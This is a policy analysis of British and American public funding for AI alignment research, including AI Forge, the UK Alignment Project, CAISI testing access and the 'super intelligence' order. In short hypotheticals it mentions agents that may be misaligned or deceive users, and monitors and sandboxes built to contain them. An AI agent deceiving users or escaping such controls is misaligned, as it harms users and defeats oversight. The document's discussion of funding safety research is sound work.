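President Biden's executive order on the *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) led to the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. In its place, he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

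Vice President Vance took the same position at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained but wanted governments to concentrate on opportunity.

The administration kept up this tone. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". In September 2026 Vance was still promoting cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Transformer attributes Collin Burns's removal after four days as CAISI's director partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer.

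The Trump administration's hostility could be expected to end the research if officials objected to the work itself, but only to change what it was called if they objected mainly to the terminology and to Biden's regulations.

Most of the evidence fits the second possibility. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan in the same order that made "dominance" official policy, and the plan recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness. NSF kept funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, its platform for examining large models. The America First Policy Institute accuses the Biden administration of trying to impose diversity programmes on bodies like CAISI, yet it wants Congress to increase CAISI's funding and protect its work from "political turnover".

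In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), Trump refused to "stifle" the industry with burdensome regulation but also said that advanced AI created new national security concerns. Research grants fit this position easily because they don't require companies to do anything.

AI safety was less partisan in Britain. A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. But Kyle dropped "safety" from the institute's name three days after Vance's speech. He may have wanted to please Washington, though he gave other reasons. The change did not prevent alignment research, since AISI opened a fund with "alignment" in its name less than six months later.

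Partisanship probably affected how American officials presented their programme. They justified it by military need and avoided the terms used in Biden's policy. Partisanship may also have made international cooperation less attractive. The Canadian and Australian institutes joined the Alignment Project, but no American agency did.

### British influence and American companies

Britain has fewer frontier developers than the United States, so it may use research to gain expertise and a say in how others develop AI. British ministers have been quite open about wanting this. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, complained that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said Britain must "shape this technology, not just be shaped by it". In *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*,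 from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, she argued that a country gains leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner". Her department named AISI as one of Britain's globally influential institutions.

In a speech in October 2026, Narayan argued that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. He recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported that in the same speech he rejected a future in which Britain depends on technologies it "cannot understand or control".

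Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* also argues that countries other than the United States and China can contribute as independent evaluators and sources of talent. Astralis is offering about $10 million in funding for work on this subject, so it is already committed to this view.

Kendall and Narayan spoke after the Alignment Project had opened, and neither was explaining why it existed. At the launch, the UK government described Britain as "uniquely positioned to lead" the global effort, but a minister might say that about almost any programme, so it is weak evidence of why the government chose this one. The example of the factory inspectors also supports hiring AISI's own staff more than it supports paying a professor at Yale. However, AISI's researchers learn something from the grants because they work closely with the teams.

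If Britain wanted its funding to give it influence over the companies, testing achieved more than grants did. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Both companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, but that did not guarantee access to their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, which relays Politico's report, adds that AISI confirmed Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

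Narayan said in October that Britain had spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies to "retain access". By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the episode suggests that British influence over American companies depends partly on the US government's consent.

The other half of this explanation is that American officials could leave alignment to companies and philanthropists. They have been willing to leave rules to companies. After six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards.

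American officials did not take the same view of research. DARPA justified AI Forge by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. Some companies do fund outside researchers, but often on a small scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits, one-fifteenth of the minimum for an AI Forge project, for work on subjects including how alignment fails.

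Philanthropy was not a convincing substitute for public funding in mid-2025 either. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, while the British fund opened with about $20 million. Resolution's $160 million grant came a year after the AI Action Plan, so it can't have influenced the plan. American officials may have assumed that the companies would solve the problem, but there is little evidence that they deliberately chose to leave it to industry.

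### Outside money

AISI presented the Alignment Project as a "coalition", and outside donors made it bigger. American agencies may have done less because they couldn't raise money this way.

NSF, like the UK government, has funded AI research with private partners. Open Philanthropy apparently paid for a larger share of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program than OpenAI did of the UK's Alignment Project, and NSF has since found corporate partners for its AI institutes and its open models for science.

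CAISI has fewer ways to raise money, but the White House gave the leading role to DARPA, which expects companies to contribute to AI Forge.

The British fund is more unusual in who contributed, since it combines money from foreign governments with money from companies whose systems the researchers may study. A purely American fund could have raised money from the companies without the foreign governments, and NSF could have approached OpenAI in 2025 as easily as AISI did. Pooling contributions therefore explains the size of the British fund better than it explains the lack of an American one.

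### Delay, wording and the "super intelligence" order

The two governments may simply have started similar work at different times and described it differently. Transformer took roughly this view in July 2025, when it wrote that the British fund came a week after the White House called for "similar funding". If so, the programmes should look more alike as AI Forge makes awards and revises its list of problems.

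The two governments' research agendas show some signs of converging. They already share several subjects, and the revised AI Forge list moved a little closer to research on misalignment.

But delay can't explain why AI Forge, unlike the British fund, sets nationality and residence requirements for project leaders. Emil Michael, the defence department's research chief, promised to keep "ruthlessly securing taxpayer-funded research from foreign exploitation" in a release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced. He was speaking about defence research in general, but the restriction looks like a deliberate policy that would have applied in 2025 too.

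On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their communications. The order, Executive Order 14434, is an unusually clear test of whether wording matters. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the old name "THE ENEMY", according to Arnold & Porter. However, the order has no penalties and does not change existing grants.

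Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every area, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The order gives the term the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, copied the old statutory definition into its *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) and replaced "artificial" with "[Super]". That definition is broad enough to cover a simple program that recommends films.

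NSF quickly changed its language. It retitled the AI page on its website, where it now says it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". The page still gives the same annual spending figure and lists the National AI Research Institutes, and its link for finding super intelligence funding still searches for "artificial intelligence".

NSF's October 2026 funding call is a better test because it came after the order. The First Lady's Presidential AI Challenge, a competition for schoolchildren, had become the Presidential SI Challenge two weeks earlier. NSF invited holders of existing AI-related education awards to apply for supplements of up to $100,000 to support student teams, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026). The students still had to build AI applications for local and national problems. Neither the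 page nor the funding call suggests that the new name moved money towards or away from alignment.

The White House's adoption of the term "super intelligence" made federal spending on AI harder to follow. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) warns that a document without the words "artificial intelligence" may still be about AI but use the new term. Someone who adds up grants by searching for "AI" could therefore find a fall in spending that never happened.

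The order is only a partial test because it fixes the meaning of the new term. Wording matters more when it determines who is eligible for funding. Suppose a university wants money to build a sandbox for an invoice agent that may be misaligned. Changing "AI control" to "SI control" in NSF's call for proposals would not affect the project's eligibility. But if NSF changed "misaligned systems" to "systems under attack", the university would have to redesign the project to defend against an attacker, such as a fraudster, or apply elsewhere.

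The definition of super intelligence could still become that important. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to put into law. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal. If Congress chose a definition covering only the most advanced models and NSF used it in funding calls, research on smaller models could lose funding. That would affect alignment researchers, who often use small models because they can afford to train them.

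### The case for open international grants

Nobody knows which field will produce a solution to alignment, or whether today's methods will still work on much more capable systems, so funders have good reason to try many ideas from any country. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for supporting the British fund, saying it wants research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

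Funding many small projects can raise the chance of an important discovery. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of making one, independent of the others. With 60 projects, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. AI Forge's $40 million would fund 26 projects at its first ceiling of $1.5 million each, and the chance would be about 41%. Each of these larger projects would need a 4.6% chance of a discovery for the group to reach 70%.

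An AI Forge project at that ceiling costs about two and a half times the most that the average British grant could. To justify the extra cost, it would have to be a little over twice as likely to succeed. That seems unlikely for a mathematician, who needs a salary and time to think, but quite plausible for a team experimenting on large models, because a small grant may not pay for their experiments at all.

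An open fund also makes sense because alignment methods work across borders. If a Canadian team finds a way to stop agents from deceiving their users, British banks can use it too. AISI can therefore fund the best proposal, even one from abroad, without losing much.

The main objection is that most of these researchers can't study the systems that matter most. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing. The British-funded team that tested alignment midtraining, for example, couldn't rule out that companies privately have better methods. Companies also don't have to adopt anything useful that outsiders find.

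NSF faces the same problem. Zegura expects the agency to be "priced out of" the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop. She still defended research "one level down", where newcomers can try disruptive ideas, if they stay close enough to the most advanced work for a good idea to be taken up there. AISI's computing credits and its contacts at the companies help researchers stay close. But the gap could widen if companies release fewer details about their models or if the US government restricts foreign access to the models, and the British government can't do much about either.

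### The case for research with a government user

A government office that uses AI agents can tell researchers which problems occur in practice. Suppose a university team builds a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.5% of an agent's honest payments. An army accounts office making 50,000 payments a day would have to deal with 250 false alarms daily, even though the error rate might look excellent in a paper. The office could report this within a week, and the team could then work on reducing false alarms.

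American agencies have a reason to take part. The America First Policy Institute reports that some agencies are delaying or abandoning AI agents because they lack clear guidance on using them securely. An agency that can't deploy an agent without a reliable monitor will want to use the finished research. The agency can also require the monitor in its contracts, which would give AI companies a commercial reason to adopt it.

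The US government can also see models that most academics can't. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government evaluators test models before release and in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can join through a task force on AI and national security. If CAISI could extend part of this access to AI Forge teams, the teams could check whether a control method works on the newest models while developers can still change those models.

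For now that is only a possibility, because the agreements give access to government evaluators but not to universities. The access also depends on politics. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed the details of the agreements from its website in the same month, without explanation.

The more basic objection is that users pay for what they need soon. An army office that wants a safer invoice agent next year has little reason to fund a theory of systems that don't yet exist, and DARPA's 12-month projects leave researchers little time to develop one. If a method of containing today's agents fails on more capable ones, the office may not find out until it already depends on the newer agents. DARPA could reduce this risk by reserving some of AI Forge's money for longer projects on questions researchers choose themselves.
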